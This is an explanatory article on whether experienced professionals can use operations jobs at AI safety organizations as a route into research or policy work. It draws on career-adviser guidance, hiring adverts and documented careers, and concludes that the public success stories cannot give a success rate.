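# Taking an operations role at an AI safety organization as a path to research work

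## What operations work is, and why people hope it leads to research

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Its organizations include small nonprofits, university centres and teams inside the big AI companies, and most of them exist to do research, influence policy, or train people for either. Operations, or ops, is the work that keeps such an organization running so that others can do its core work. It covers finance, hiring, visa applications, legal compliance, events, the office, and the systems everybody relies on.

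Some professionals who want to do safety research or policy consider taking an operations or support job first and moving into that work once they are inside an organization. People in the field disagree about this plan. In *Operations management*, the nonprofit career adviser 80,000 Hours warmly recommends operations as a career, but not as a way into research. To judge the plan, readers need some idea of what the jobs involve, which is hard to tell from their titles, and of what counts as research.

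In AI safety, "operations" has a broader meaning than in most industries, where it usually refers to making and delivering the product. The broader usage comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and that much of AI safety grew out of. In a guide for people considering these jobs, Pineapple Operations (2022) defined operations as everything that supports the core work, and added that "administration" might be the better term.

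### What the work consists of

Catalyze Impact is an incubator that helps people found AI safety organizations. Within about a year, its programme and operations manager did all of this:

- tracked and scored applicants to the incubation programme, interviewed candidates, and sent out decisions and feedback
- dealt with the venue, invited speakers, wrote the participants' handbook and organized a mixer
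- devised a process for matching co-founders
- handled payments and reimbursements
- promoted the programme, managed the website and designed some graphics
- wrote feedback surveys, chased people to fill them in, and worked out which numbers would show whether the programme was any good
- automated repetitive steps in the organization's databases
- looked after data protection, and the financial records that the accountant and the fiscal sponsor (a charity that lends its legal status to a smaller project) needed

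Much of this work was new to the person doing it, and none of it requires reading a machine learning paper. Any careful person can process a reimbursement, but deciding whom to interview or which people should start an organization together requires a view about what AI safety needs.

Operations work also has a different rhythm from research. Operations staff get requests all day and keep many small projects going at once, and Pineapple Operations lists enjoying this among the main signs of fit. Researchers need long stretches on one problem. The standard of success differs too. A payment system has to work nearly every time, and 80,000 Hours observes that colleagues take good operations for granted and notice the mistakes.

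### From office manager to chief operating officer

Small organizations usually hire junior operations generalists, who do a bit of everything. Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that works on international cooperation over extreme AI risks, advertised for an operations associate who would be its second operations generalist. As organizations grow, they hire specialists who work full time on one function, such as finance, recruiting or office management.

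An executive assistant works for one senior person. In its advert *Executive Assistant to the CEO* (2025), 80,000 Hours described a mix of inbox and calendar work and projects across the organization. Much of the work was routine, but the assistant would get more responsibility as they built up "context and trust". Good assistants answer email on the senior person's behalf and stand in for them at lower-stakes meetings. A chief of staff has more responsibility and may take over part of the leader's job entirely, such as running a hiring round.

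According to 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a chief operating officer (COO) helps make the organization's strategic decisions, then builds the management structures, hiring processes and pay policies to carry them out. Someone else almost always handles payroll and taxes. A person who works in operations at a safety organization might therefore order the lunches or help decide whether to double the headcount, and advice that suits one of these roles may be useless for the other.

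People who hire in the field also talk about "hard ops" and "soft ops". Hard ops means specialist support functions such as finance, law and HR. Professionals from outside AI safety often fill these posts, since knowledge of a field like accounting carries over mostly unchanged. Soft ops means programme management, talent management and similar work that requires frequent judgement about the field's priorities. In the Catalyze Impact list, data protection is hard ops and matching co-founders is soft ops. In AI safety hiring, "generalist" can also mean anyone, at any level of seniority, who manages people and projects and does not do research.

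Besides competence, soft ops requires what employers call "context", a working knowledge of AI safety's ideas, organizations and priorities. 80,000 Hours gives several reasons why employers want it in senior hires. A team that thinks human extinction is possible within ten years will spend money and time in ways that someone with ordinary nonprofit experience would not expect, and its managers have to make decisions with that possibility in mind. People also tend to enjoy the work more when they believe in the mission. And busy staff are reluctant to spend time teaching newcomers what they could have learned beforehand. Context matters less in narrower jobs; someone building an IT system needs less of it than someone planning a fellowship. Practitioners disagree about how long it takes to acquire, with guesses ranging from two or three weeks to several months.

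### What would count as moving into research

Core research means producing the technical or governance findings that a safety organization exists to produce. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* describes technical researchers as scientists or engineers at AI companies, universities or independent nonprofits who, for example, run experiments on models or work on theory. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* covers governance research, such as studying which policies are politically and technically feasible, forecasting AI capabilities, and developing methods for testing whether a system is dangerous.

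Policy work overlaps with governance research, but a policy adviser or legislative staffer may publish nothing and spend the week drafting rules and persuading officials. Somebody in operations who wants to move into policy is aiming for a job like that, and booking rooms for a policy conference is still operations work.

Research management is a loosely used term for planning, supervising and supporting other people's research projects. MATS, a selective fellowship that pairs aspiring safety researchers with experienced mentors, says its research managers create the conditions for researchers to thrive while the researchers advance the field. Cameron Holmes, who did the job in London in 2025 after ten years as a technical product manager in finance, describes it in detail in *About my Job*. The mentors provided most of the research supervision, while Holmes met each fellow for about half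 an hour a week, helped set goals, read drafts, questioned plans and sorted out practical problems. Asked to divide fifteen "skill points" among the parts of the role, Holmes gave six to managing people, four to research supervision, three to project management and two to life coaching.

Holmes eventually spent less than half the week managing research directly. The rest went to managing other research managers and to internal projects, which included setting up a catering system and looking for office space. The *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)* role at GovAI, a governance research organization, also includes grading applications, recruiting supervisors and running events.

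Research manager roles have broad entry requirements, which helps experienced outsiders to some extent. MATS's advert *Research Manager* (2026) asks for two to five years of experience and accepts project management or people management as well as technical research. But taking the job does not make someone a researcher, and 80,000 Hours' *Research management* points out that the managers who help set an organization's strategy have usually been researchers already. "Moving into research" should mean that producing findings becomes the person's main job. Some operations staff at small organizations do research on the side, and Pineapple Operations advises them to ask in advance how much time they will really have for it, since operations work takes priority when the two conflict.

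### The case for starting in operations

People drawn to the plan are often well into a career. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports interviews with professionals averaging about fifteen years of experience in fields such as law, government, technology and consulting. They worried about catastrophic risk and wanted to use their existing skills to address it. Having children had made some of them feel this more strongly.

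Suppose someone who has run teams and budgets but has no research publications wants to do governance research. The common way in is through a research fellowship, a fixed-term training programme such as MATS, but these fellowships reject most applicants. Meanwhile, safety organizations keep saying they are short of people who can run things. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) calls support roles neglected even though they multiply the impact of others. In *To the Bat Mobile!! My Mid-Career Transition into AI Safety*, a project leader with more than a decade in social business, education and consulting describes reading hundreds of job adverts and finding that their non-technical skills matched posts in operations, people management and talent. A supporter of the operations route would ask why the aspiring governance researcher should keep applying for a job they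 cannot get when a nearby organization wants the skills they already have.

People who take operations roles as a path to research expect to learn about AI safety on the job, without having to study at night. 80,000 Hours quotes Carrick Flynn, who flew from the United States on four days' notice to take a three-week contract as office manager at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, for the chance to become fluent in the field. Flynn says one could learn a huge amount there "through osmosis", make contacts, and find out what to study or do next. Flynn later went into research management, but warns that the case is probably not typical because Flynn started with a strong CV.

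Operations staff make contacts because they deal with researchers, speakers, funders and applicants. Perhaps more importantly, they can earn trust. Employers want evidence that a candidate makes good decisions about AI safety, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that people outside the field have few ways to practise or show this. A year of visible, reliable work inside an organization is better evidence than an interview. Some employers also like to hire operations staff who could switch to other roles later, and fast-growing organizations keep creating new roles. On this view, an operations job is a paid apprenticeship in which people also find out whether research is as attractive as it looked from outside.

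### Three questions inside the plan

Discussions of the plan tend to treat three separate questions as one: whether the person can get the operations job, whether the job will lead to research or policy work, and whether it is worth doing if it doesn't. A seasoned finance director might get hired quickly, never work on research, and still be glad of the job, while someone with a half-finished doctorate might find the same job a frustrating detour.

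Newcomers can't count on getting an operations job, at least not a soft or senior one. They hope to gain context from the job, but employers want them to have it before they are hired. Some organizations do teach it to new staff, through reading groups, conferences and mentoring, while others expect applicants to have learned it already. Jim, an urban planning consultant with thirty years of leadership experience, tells his story in *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* (2025). He spent about 740 hours over roughly a year on courses, conferences, meetings, applications and contract work, and some months later MATS made him its operations director. Looking back, he thought his core skills had hardly changed, but he understood the field better and knew more of the people in it.

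Whether the job leads to research depends on what research employers look for. 80,000 Hours notes in passing that researchers can point to tangible outputs in a way that managers cannot, so an operations manager who applies for a research post will compete with people who have written papers. Knowing the field and being trusted in it might get the application a careful reading, and a sympathetic colleague might offer a small project that produces a first paper. The cases that show how often this happens are those of people whose main work later became research or policy, and for whom the operations job made a difference. A promotion to COO is not evidence either way, and someone with a strong enough CV might have moved into research or policy without the operations job.

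If the move to research never comes, the job has to be worth doing for its value to the organization and to the person. The usual argument for its value to the organization is that operations staff make their colleagues more productive. 80,000 Hours' *Become an executive assistant for someone doing especially high-impact work* estimates that an excellent assistant might make someone 10% more productive, which would be like having a tenth of that person's impact. The figure is a rough guess, and it doesn't account for who else would have taken the job. If the next candidate would have raised productivity by 8%, this assistant adds only two percentage points. Estimating an assistant's impact therefore requires judging both the value of the boss's work and the quality of the other applicants.

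The personal benefit of operations work is career capital, meaning skills, connections and credentials that improve a person's later options. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that many operations jobs, especially junior ones, are not ideal for this, but thinks they are better than their reputation suggests. Budgeting and hiring skills are useful almost anywhere, though that may not matter much to someone set on research.

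### What an experienced person gives up

Salaries at AI safety organizations have risen and are often good for the nonprofit sector, but 80,000 Hours accepts that people with the experience it wants may earn more elsewhere. Pineapple Operations found that British operations jobs in effective altruism were mostly advertised at £35,000 to £75,000 in 2022, and jobs in San Francisco and Boston at $70,000 to $170,000. At least three of the people in *New talent is coming to AI safety* had left stable, well-paid work while they had families to support.

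Seniority is harder to judge. Someone who used to have an assistant may find that a small organization's director also does the administrative chores. In *Some Scattered Thoughts on Operations*, written after a year in operations, Eli Nathan says that outsiders who hear about his job generally assume he wants to do something else in the long run. Several operations staff had also told him they missed academia or research.

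For people who want to do research, the main drawback of an operations role may be that it leaves too little time to practise. Operations staff at small organizations may have little slack for courses or independent study, and the weeks before an event can take up their evenings too. A year on this schedule leaves room for few experiments or drafts. For some people that could be a great loss, since 80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally talented people from other quantitative fields move into AI safety in less than a year.

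## What career advisers and operations staff say

80,000 Hours gives the best-known warning against using operations as a way into research. In one sentence of a discussion about how far people can rise from junior operations jobs, it says that "one transition that doesn't normally work is from operations into research" and advises people who want to do research to start elsewhere. The warning was still on its site in July 2026.

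The evidence behind this warning is thin. 80,000 Hours drew mainly on its 2017 survey of talent needs and on input from twelve people who had worked in operations, often as leaders, at places such as the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety research group. It says some of the review may be "a bit out of date" but thinks the broad points still hold. The survey questions it reports asked which skills leaders needed and how much they valued recent hires, not whether operations staff became researchers. The warning therefore presumably comes from what the twelve, and the advisers themselves, had seen. That deserves some weight, since people who run small research organizations would probably notice if their office managers often became researchers, but they had seen only a few organizations, at a time when the field was much smaller.

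80,000 Hours gives no success rate, and "doesn't normally work" could mean several things. Many operations staff may have applied for research posts and failed, or hardly any may have tried. Or they may have arrived wanting to do research and then changed their minds. One technical researcher became co-director of the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, planning to return to research after a year, but found running organizations more enjoyable. Someone who is certain they want to do research has good reason to worry about the first possibility, but much less reason to worry about the last.

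80,000 Hours also doesn't mention policy in its warning. That probably isn't encouragement, because it may not have had policy jobs in mind. Still, some likely obstacles, such as a lack of published papers, should matter less for drafting rules and persuading officials than for running experiments.

### Promotion and proximity

In the same review, 80,000 Hours is much more hopeful about other kinds of career progress. It has seen many people start in junior operations roles and quickly take on major responsibility, both within operations and outside it. Their organizations were growing fast, and people with management skills were scarce. Operations work also let them learn how the whole organization worked and get to know everyone in it.

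In its 2026 review of scaling organizations, 80,000 Hours adds that many safety organizations struggle to hire experienced managers who understand their outlook, so they train and promote junior staff instead. One expert would accept several years less management experience in a candidate who could stand in for the organization's leaders on strategy. But the promotions in this review are to senior management and operations posts, and it contains nothing about moving into research. 80,000 Hours refers junior readers to the older review, which includes the warning.

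An operations associate who does well gets more operations to run, and may eventually run the whole organization. That can be a fine career, but each promotion rewards work other than research.

Carrick Flynn's claim about learning "through osmosis" is more relevant to would-be researchers. Tanya Singh, who was executive assistant to the philosopher Nick Bostrom at the Future of Humanity Institute, supports it in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Tanya Singh on ending the operations management bottleneck in effective altruism*. She said operations staff have the privilege of talking to people across the field and absorbing what they know, while researchers often have to tune out everything except their own problem.

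Other operations staff have felt left out. *Some problems in operations at EA orgs* (2022) records a brainstorm among staff from roughly eight to twelve organizations linked to effective altruism. Some complained that nobody invited them to retreats or told them enough about strategy, and that employers assumed they had no interest or expertise in the subject matter. The organizers had asked for problems, so the list can't show how common these were. But it suggests that how much operations staff learn depends on whether colleagues include them in discussions. An executive assistant who sits in on a director's meetings will hear more about AI safety than someone who runs payroll.

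Even where working near researchers helps, it may only be a first step. Flynn, whom 80,000 Hours quotes, thought it could prepare someone to choose a graduate programme wisely. The operations job would help them decide what to study and the degree would train them, but this route takes years longer than moving directly from operations into research.

### Why the move might fail

The usual explanation is that constant task-switching is poor preparation for sustained work. The Catalyze Impact manager described earlier calls operations the opposite of research in this respect. The manager advises planning for no more than 80% of one's capacity, because things always go wrong. A "5-minute task" started at five o'clock can turn into ten tasks and last until eight. The remaining 20% is meant for such emergencies, so it can't be relied on as time for reading papers.

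This is a good reason to doubt that operations work trains people for research, but a weaker reason to think that operations staff can't do research. 80,000 Hours notes that many people in these roles are good at research by ordinary standards, and that some have done or started doctorates. They chose operations because, compared with others in the community, they were stronger at it than at research. They could presumably still do focused work if they had uninterrupted time. The greater risk is that they go a year or two without practising research or showing their managers that they can do it.

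The most serious obstacle seems to be that operations work gives a person nothing to show a research employer. Well-run events and accurate accounts are little evidence of whether someone can choose a good question or design an experiment. Research experience also seems to get little credit in operations hiring. A comment under Eli Nathan's *Why you might be getting rejected from (junior) operations jobs* lists a challenging research project and academic credentials among the things that don't count as relevant experience for a junior operations post. They probably won't hurt an application, but they might not help much either. If employers generally see it this way, they are unlikely to give operations experience much credit when hiring researchers.

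Lawyers and product managers without papers face this obstacle too. Someone who published a few papers before taking the operations job largely avoids it, at least until those papers get old.

The employer also still needs the original job done. In *Appreciating Stable Support Roles at EA Orgs*, Amy Labenz, who manages operations staff in the effective altruism community, describes a teammate who kept asking for new projects. Labenz wanted to be supportive but thought the team would be better off if the teammate stuck to a narrower role, because the core tasks were vital and Labenz was much worse at them. Recruiting a replacement for such a person can take months, and the new hire may need months or even years more to work at the same level. The teammate turned out to prefer the narrower role too, and had been asking for more because they believed good employees constantly expand their jobs.

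Labenz doesn't object to people changing roles, and the teammate wasn't trying to become a researcher. But an organization would have the same incentive to keep an aspiring researcher in operations, and the incentive gets stronger the better they are at the job. An excellent operations manager is hard to replace, while a research team can usually find another promising beginner. This could easily delay a move within the organization, but it shouldn't stop anyone from applying for research jobs elsewhere, so it can't be the whole explanation.

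Pineapple Operations warns that some organizations offer little chance of moving into other roles, and that small ones may have no good mentors. One item from the 2022 brainstorm is "(Sometimes) Dead-end", followed by a question about what is above. The rapid promotions that 80,000 Hours described were at organizations that were expanding. A team that stays at fifteen people needs only one operations director, so the next person down may have to wait for the director to leave before being promoted.

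Forethought's *Operations Associate / Manager* advert from summer 2026 lists several career directions for the person hired, but research isn't one of them. Forethought is a nonprofit that researches how to handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, and it was looking for the second member of its operations team. Forethought says that if it stays small, the main opportunity is to take full charge of several areas of operations, or to replace the director of operations, who has no plans to leave. If it grows, there will be more and bigger operations work. A strong performer might also join a new organization as its founding operations person, or leave for a more senior or specialized job elsewhere.

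### Can a small organization offer more?

Supporters of the plan reasonably reply that job titles mean little in a team of six. Pineapple Operations says that some operations roles include research or programme work as needed. It quotes Emily Thai, operations manager at the climate charity Giving Green, whose job has covered operations, communications and research in proportions that change with her teammates' strengths. Forethought says that someone who excels at one part of its role, or at a related function, will probably be able to move towards that work.

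Blurred roles can also work against a would-be researcher. Thai's first two jobs after college were meant to be mainly technical and research work, but because the teams were small, Thai did more and more operations. Thai enjoyed this, but someone set on research might not have. Small organizations always have invoices to pay and visas to sort out, and these have deadlines, which a literature review usually doesn't. *Writing about my job*, an operations manager's account from 2022, says that people in the role don't do the "real" work that the organization exists for.

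A more careful approach is to agree on a research share before accepting the job, though Pineapple Operations warns that employers can't always predict how much time will be free. One day a week over a 45-week working year comes to 45 days, or nine full-time weeks split into single days. That might be enough for a modest paper if the person has a definite project and a researcher who will read the drafts, but probably not if the day keeps moving because of conferences. An applicant would do better to ask what the last person in the job produced in their research time than whether the organization is open to the idea.

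One answer in *AMA* (Bernath, Fukui, Herrmann and colleagues, 2021), an online question session with seven operations staff, describes an organization where people could ask colleagues in other areas for help and join projects outside their own area. A few such projects could show a sceptical colleague that someone in operations understands the subject, though they wouldn't be enough to make that person a researcher.

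It may be more realistic to plan on leaving. Forethought advertises a permanent post as a "tour of duty", in which the new hire commits by default to only eighteen months and then decides whether to stay. It says it supports staff who move to more impactful work and will happily give them time off for work trials at other organizations. An employee could in principle use that time to try out for a research post, though the advert doesn't promise any research training.

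### Do recruiters mind if applicants want to leave for research?

There is little direct evidence that admitting to research ambitions leads to rejection. Nathan doesn't include it among five common reasons that applicants for junior operations jobs are rejected, which are poor writing, weak work tests, sloppy application materials, unclear experience or interest, and bad references or reputation. Nathan had been deeply involved in only one hiring round, so the list is hardly definitive, but the seven people in the 2021 question session didn't raise the problem either.

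Nathan says applicants have to show they are suitable for the role and excited about it. Many people apply for operations jobs without much enthusiasm because the field has few other openings. Nathan doesn't blame them, but points out that recruiters can choose someone just as talented with a clearer reason for applying. A candidate who devotes their cover letter to their research interests may be rejected for that reason, even if the organization has no policy against hiring future researchers.

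Employers also have reasons to prefer people who will stay. One participant in the question session had heard complaints about high turnover, with senior staff under stress and junior staff bored by administration. The participant thought people could do more good by staying in operations and sparing their organization another costly hire. Singh told Wiblin and Harris that organizations need people with long careers in operations, because those who leave take their relationships and unwritten knowledge with them. One remedy suggested in the 2022 brainstorm was to stop looking for people with PhDs and pick those "with less option value", meaning people with fewer attractive alternatives. This was a suggestion, not anyone's hiring rule, but it would count against applicants who hope to move into research.

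Forethought, by contrast, has an eighteen-month option, and 80,000 Hours thinks it's better to hire people who can switch roles. Employers differ, so an applicant can ask how long they would want someone to stay. Hiding the plan to move into research seems unwise in any case, because people who take this route hope to earn the trust of the same researchers and managers they would be misleading.

### Is operations worth choosing for itself?

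If the move to research never happens, the plan's value depends on how valuable operations work is. Peter Wildeford and Abraham Rowe, who worked together for several years at the research organization Rethink Priorities, disagree about how valuable it is, though less than it first appears.

Wildeford thinks more people in effective altruism should choose operations, management and other "doer" careers over research, and that these careers deserve higher status. He thinks many people keep pursuing research despite obvious operational strengths, and feel they must fail at it before they can do anything else. He started out in research, where he says he was average or worse, and then switched to management. He thinks the switch gave him much more impact and probably led to at least a dozen additional researchers.

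Rowe was Rethink Priorities' chief operating officer for four years, while it grew from around ten staff to more than a hundred within its legal umbrella. He doubts that his operations work had much impact, because operations staff are relatively easy to hire. In the 2021 question session, Rethink Priorities reported no trouble finding well-qualified candidates. Nathan observed in *Some Scattered Thoughts on Operations* that many organizations had successfully hired from outside the community.

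The disagreement is mainly about how good the next applicant would have been. 80,000 Hours argues that excellent operations staff are much better than good ones, and that an applicant who isn't hired can do something useful elsewhere. The second point holds only if that applicant finds something useful to do. In later comments, Rowe accepted that senior roles are harder to fill and agreed that more people should consider "doer" careers, especially founding organizations, though he would like even more people to earn money and donate it. He also suggested that he and Wildeford might be seeing different parts of the market, since he hires for operations and Wildeford hires researchers.

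Career advisers mostly lean toward Wildeford's view. In 2025, Probably Good, another careers organization, announced a guide saying that operations can have a strong positive impact in the right organization and cause. But this advice suits people with a talent for operations better than people using it as a route to other work. Wildeford himself moved from research into management, and 80,000 Hours' *Organisation building* mentions academic philosophers who did the same. A reluctant operations manager who leaves after a year may be worse for the organization than the second-choice applicant would have been, particularly if a replacement takes months to train.

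### The cost of a slow route

Working in operations also delays research, which matters more if AI will soon do much of that research. For someone who expects human safety researchers to remain useful for another ten years, two years in operations would take up a fifth of that period, or half if they expect only four years. The loss is smaller for someone who would otherwise spend those two years applying to fellowships and being rejected. If managing people turns out to be harder to automate than research, the operations job might last longer, although Forethought already expects its new hire to look for operations work that AI can take over.

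The technical researcher who went to run the Cambridge AI Safety Hub thinks management work may well stay useful for longer than research, because AI companies are racing to automate research and development. But they accept that anyone who expects human safety research to be useful only for a short time might reasonably put research first. Someone with that view has little reason to spend two years of that time in operations.

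## What documented careers show

Carrick Flynn came closer to moving from operations into research than most people whose careers are public. He started as a temporary office manager at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. 80,000 Hours reports that within about two years he was doing research management as assistant director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which was then also at Oxford. He later did research himself as a research fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, according to its staff profile, *Carrick Flynn*. Several of his publications there deal with export controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them.

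Flynn thought his strong CV made his case untypical. He has a law degree from Yale and has worked for public interest organizations in places such as Kenya, Liberia and Timor-Leste. On paper he was already a plausible policy researcher. He probably lacked knowledge of AI and contacts among the people working on it, and even a short time in the right office could help with both. Someone without his background could have done the same temporary job and had much less to offer when GovAI needed an assistant director.

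Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh already had a route into research when he became project manager at FHI. In 80,000 Hours' *Bringing it all together* (2013), he says that after a PhD in comparative genomics he was choosing between that job and a postdoc, the usual next step for an academic. Running an arts organization had shown him that he could manage, and he thought it fairly rare to be good at both research and management. The job was also much closer to research than an office manager's. It involved setting research priorities, writing grant applications, recruiting researchers and talking to policymakers, and he kept publishing peer-reviewed papers during it.

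Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh managed an Oxford programme on the impacts of future technology from 2011 to 2014, according to his profile at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. By 2013 he was also setting up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge as its founding executive director. His CSaP profile says he led CSER's major research projects from 2015 to 2020 and directs a programme on the governance of advanced AI. He rose quickly, from project manager to executive director in two years, but he was already a trained researcher when he started.

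### Moves into governance research

Markus Anderljung is the most encouraging example for someone with a business background. In *Fireside Chat*, he and Garfinkel compare how they got into AI governance. Anderljung had studied the history and philosophy of science, worked as a management consultant for a few years, and run Effective Altruism Sweden for about a year. He then applied to several organizations, including GovAI, that might need someone for operations and recruitment. He saw his advantage as being "a management consultant who understands the research". He hadn't decided that AI governance mattered more than anything else.

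Markus Anderljung joined GovAI in 2018. In *AMA Markus Anderljung PM at GovAI FHI*, Anderljung (2020) described his job as a project manager, which combined recruitment, research management, policy engagement and operations. He had been closely involved in several research projects, most led by other people, including work on what the public and machine learning researchers think about AI governance. In 2021 he co-authored an article in *Science*. He also became GovAI's deputy director and spent a secondment at the UK Cabinet Office advising on AI regulation. He was head of policy by the time CNAS, a Washington think tank, made him an adjunct fellow (CNAS, 2023). He is now director of policy and research (GovAI, *Markus Anderljung*).

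Anderljung seems to have moved gradually, as research and policy took up more of his job. The job included some of both from early on, which helped. He complained in 2020 that people used "operations" to mean "not-research", which lumps together very different skills. Someone who hears only that he "started in operations" might take a payroll job and expect the same result.

Anderljung's old job may be harder to find at GovAI now, because GovAI has since hired separate staff for recruitment, people operations, research management, executive support and the office. A hiring specialist there probably sees less of the research than Anderljung did when he was doing several of these jobs at once. A new organization with six employees might still combine them in one role.

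It is also unclear whether people at the time needed to start in operations. Ben Garfinkel, the other speaker in the conversation, became a research assistant in AI governance in the field's early days, when Allan Dafoe was starting GovAI and looking for researchers. Garfinkel did this while also working at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). His highest credential was an undergraduate degree in an unrelated subject, and he agrees that he was somewhat lucky. Newcomers can get research jobs as well as operations jobs when almost nobody works in a field, so these early careers may mostly reflect good timing.

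Rose Hadshar made the clearest change of occupation. According to Forethought's page *Rose Hadshar*, she was a project manager at FHI, then spent three years as a contract AI governance researcher for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and for Blueprint Biosecurity. After that she joined Forethought as a researcher and has written about AI-enabled coups and how fast AI progress might accelerate.

The contract work probably mattered a lot because it gave Hadshar research to show an employer, including a report on AI risk and timelines that she helped draft for the Forecasting Research Institute. She seems to have done most of this research after leaving project management. Forethought doesn't say what she had studied or how she got the first contract, so her FHI job may have been decisive or only a small help.

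Haydn Belfield has been both a research associate and an academic project manager at CSER since January 2017, according to the University of Oxford's *Haydn Belfield*, so he didn't really move from one kind of work to the other. In CSER's *Meet researcher Haydn Belfield*, he recalls that the centre advertised for someone with policy, fundraising and research experience. He already had all three, having worked for Labour MPs and for CEA and co-written a report on existential risk for the Finnish government.

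Belfield has since published more than fifty papers and begun a doctorate in international relations, while CSER tripled in size. His career is a good argument for looking for jobs that include research from the first day, but it doesn't suggest that someone who starts in purely administrative work will get to do research later.

### Moves into senior management

Malo Bourgon joined MIRI, the early AI safety research group, in 2012, shortly after a master's degree in engineering. According to MIRI's *Malo Bourgon*, he rose from program management analyst to chief operating officer (COO) and then chief executive. When he became COO, MIRI put him in charge of its operations team, events, finances and internal systems. Bourgon told 80,000 Hours that people at MIRI were always trying to "eat" their superior's job. He took over what he could from the executive director, while the office manager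 tried to take over Bourgon's work.

Bourgon took on more management at each step, but he also gained some influence over research. After he became chief executive, MIRI gave him and two senior colleagues separate budgets to fund technical research, because the three disagreed about which directions were promising. So he helps choose what researchers work on, though his own job is to run the organization.

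His successor as COO also came up through operations. According to MIRI's *Alex Vermeer*, Vermeer joined in the same year, with an engineering degree from the same university, and has worked on planning, recruitment and internal systems. Both men had more technical training than most operations staff and worked beside technical researchers for over a decade. Their careers show how far someone can advance at a research organization without becoming a researcher. They may never have wanted to do research, though, so their careers don't count as failed attempts at it.

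80,000 Hours gives two more examples of rapid promotion. Tara Mac Aulay joined CEA as head of operations and became chief executive, but she started in a senior role, and CEA is an effective altruism organization, not an AI safety research group. Kyle Scott started as a personal assistant at FHI and became a manager by moving to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Neither example is much evidence of how a junior assistant becomes a researcher.

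### Where are the technical researchers?

None of these people moved from operations into technical safety research, and there doesn't seem to be a confirmed public example of anyone who did. Some probably exist, but a machine learning researcher who spent three months in operations ten years ago has no particular reason to mention it in a staff profile. Still, the governance examples are fairly easy to find, and the lack of technical ones fits 80,000 Hours' warning about the route.

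Moves in the opposite direction are easier to document. According to the CSER page *Sam Clarke*, Clarke researched the risks of advanced AI before becoming GovAI's strategy manager. Peter Wildeford, discussed earlier, also went from research into management. Researchers who make this change use their existing knowledge every day in the new job, whereas operations staff moving into research have to show skills they may never have needed in their old one.

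A technical researcher who became co-director of the Cambridge AI Safety Hub planned to return to research, perhaps through a PhD, and was well prepared to do so. A year later they were instead managing the hiring, team, programmes and events of a larger AI safety organization, and were glad of it.

From outside, this would look like another failure to move from operations into research, but the person no longer wanted to move. People who take an operations job as a stepping stone may find that their preferences change, which might be a good outcome even if it would have sounded like a bad one at the start.

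### What three other job changers found

Jim, the former planning consultant, wanted an operations job for its own sake, and it was still hard to get one. Jim (2025) reports submitting 24 applications in 2024 and 27 more in the first four months of 2025. In those four months he did seven work tests, which took 27 hours, and had eight interviews with five organizations. He counts fifty rejections. He became operations director at MATS on 3 June 2025.

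His decades of leadership experience were not enough to get him into AI safety quickly. He spent six months as a part-time, volunteer chief operating officer for a small AI safety research group, where he mostly helped write funding proposals. He also drew up an operations budget for CEA as a contractor. When MATS asked for references, he could offer three people from the field. He credits family support and financial flexibility with giving him the time to do this work.

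An aspiring researcher who went through the same search would have spent more than a year just getting an operations job, the first step of the plan. They might reasonably compare this with spending the year on research. Jim didn't have this problem because he wanted the operations job itself.

Cameron Holmes went straight from finance to research management. The profile *Cameron Holmes* describes 18 months of preparation alongside a full-time job and two young children. He made ten applications without getting an interview. He took an AI alignment course and completed a technical project for it. Before leaving finance, he also helped run an internship programme much like MATS, which he joined in January 2025 at a substantial pay cut.

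In his case, people management and a little technical work were enough, without an operations job in between. Someone with similar experience could apply for research management jobs now. An operations job might give them more context first, but they may not need one.

Vaidehi Agarwalla went from operations manager to product manager at Momentum. In Pineapple Operations' guide, Agarwalla says they expected to suit operations for several years but lost motivation once the early learning was over, especially on repetitive tasks. They had been drawn to the work mainly by the feeling that nobody else would do it. They also missed building things with other people.

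After a conversation with managers, Agarwalla switched from operations to product work and estimates that the change improved their performance from a B to an A. So people do leave operations for other kinds of work, sometimes with their managers' help. But a product team can probably use someone who knows how the organization works and gets things done, even if they have never published anything, while a research team usually wants more than that.

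### How the careers compare

The table covers the people who began in operations or project management and later became researchers or senior managers, along with Belfield, who combined the two.

| Person | Before | First post | Later work | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrick Flynn | Yale law degree | Temporary office manager, FHI | Research management, then policy research | About two years to research management |
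| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Genomics PhD, running an arts organization | Project manager, FHI | Executive director of CSER, then head of an AI governance programme | About two years to executive director |
| Markus Anderljung | Consulting, running a nonprofit | Project manager, GovAI | Policy and research leadership | Under five years to head of policy |
| Rose Hadshar | Not stated | Project manager, FHI | Contract research, then a research post | Three years of contract work before joining Forethought |
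| Haydn Belfield | Politics, policy reports | Project manager and research associate, CSER | Both roles, plus a doctorate | Research from the start |
| Malo Bourgon | Engineering master's | Program management analyst, MIRI | COO, then chief executive | Over ten years to chief executive |
| Tara Mac Aulay | Not stated | Head of operations, CEA | Chief executive | Not stated |
| Kyle Scott | Not stated | Personal assistant, FHI | Manager at another organization | Not stated |

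The research careers are all in governance, policy or the study of catastrophic risk, where a lawyer or former parliamentary researcher already has relevant training. The known earlier backgrounds are strong. Flynn is the only one who definitely began with ordinary office work. The others had project management jobs that could involve a good deal of contact with research, and Belfield's included doing research.

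These five people also worked at a few closely connected places. GovAI was part of FHI in 2020, and Ó hÉigeartaigh went from FHI to set up CSER, which later hired Belfield. These were small university centres in a new field, with few established career paths and more work than people to do it. FHI closed in 2024. The five careers aren't independent tests of the plan, and a good outcome at FHI in 2016 is rather weak evidence of what an applicant can expect at a fifty-person nonprofit in 2026.

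### Why success stories can't give a success rate

The public careers don't show how often the plan succeeds, because they don't show how many people tried it. Four people who moved into research would be impressive if eight had tried and discouraging if four hundred had.

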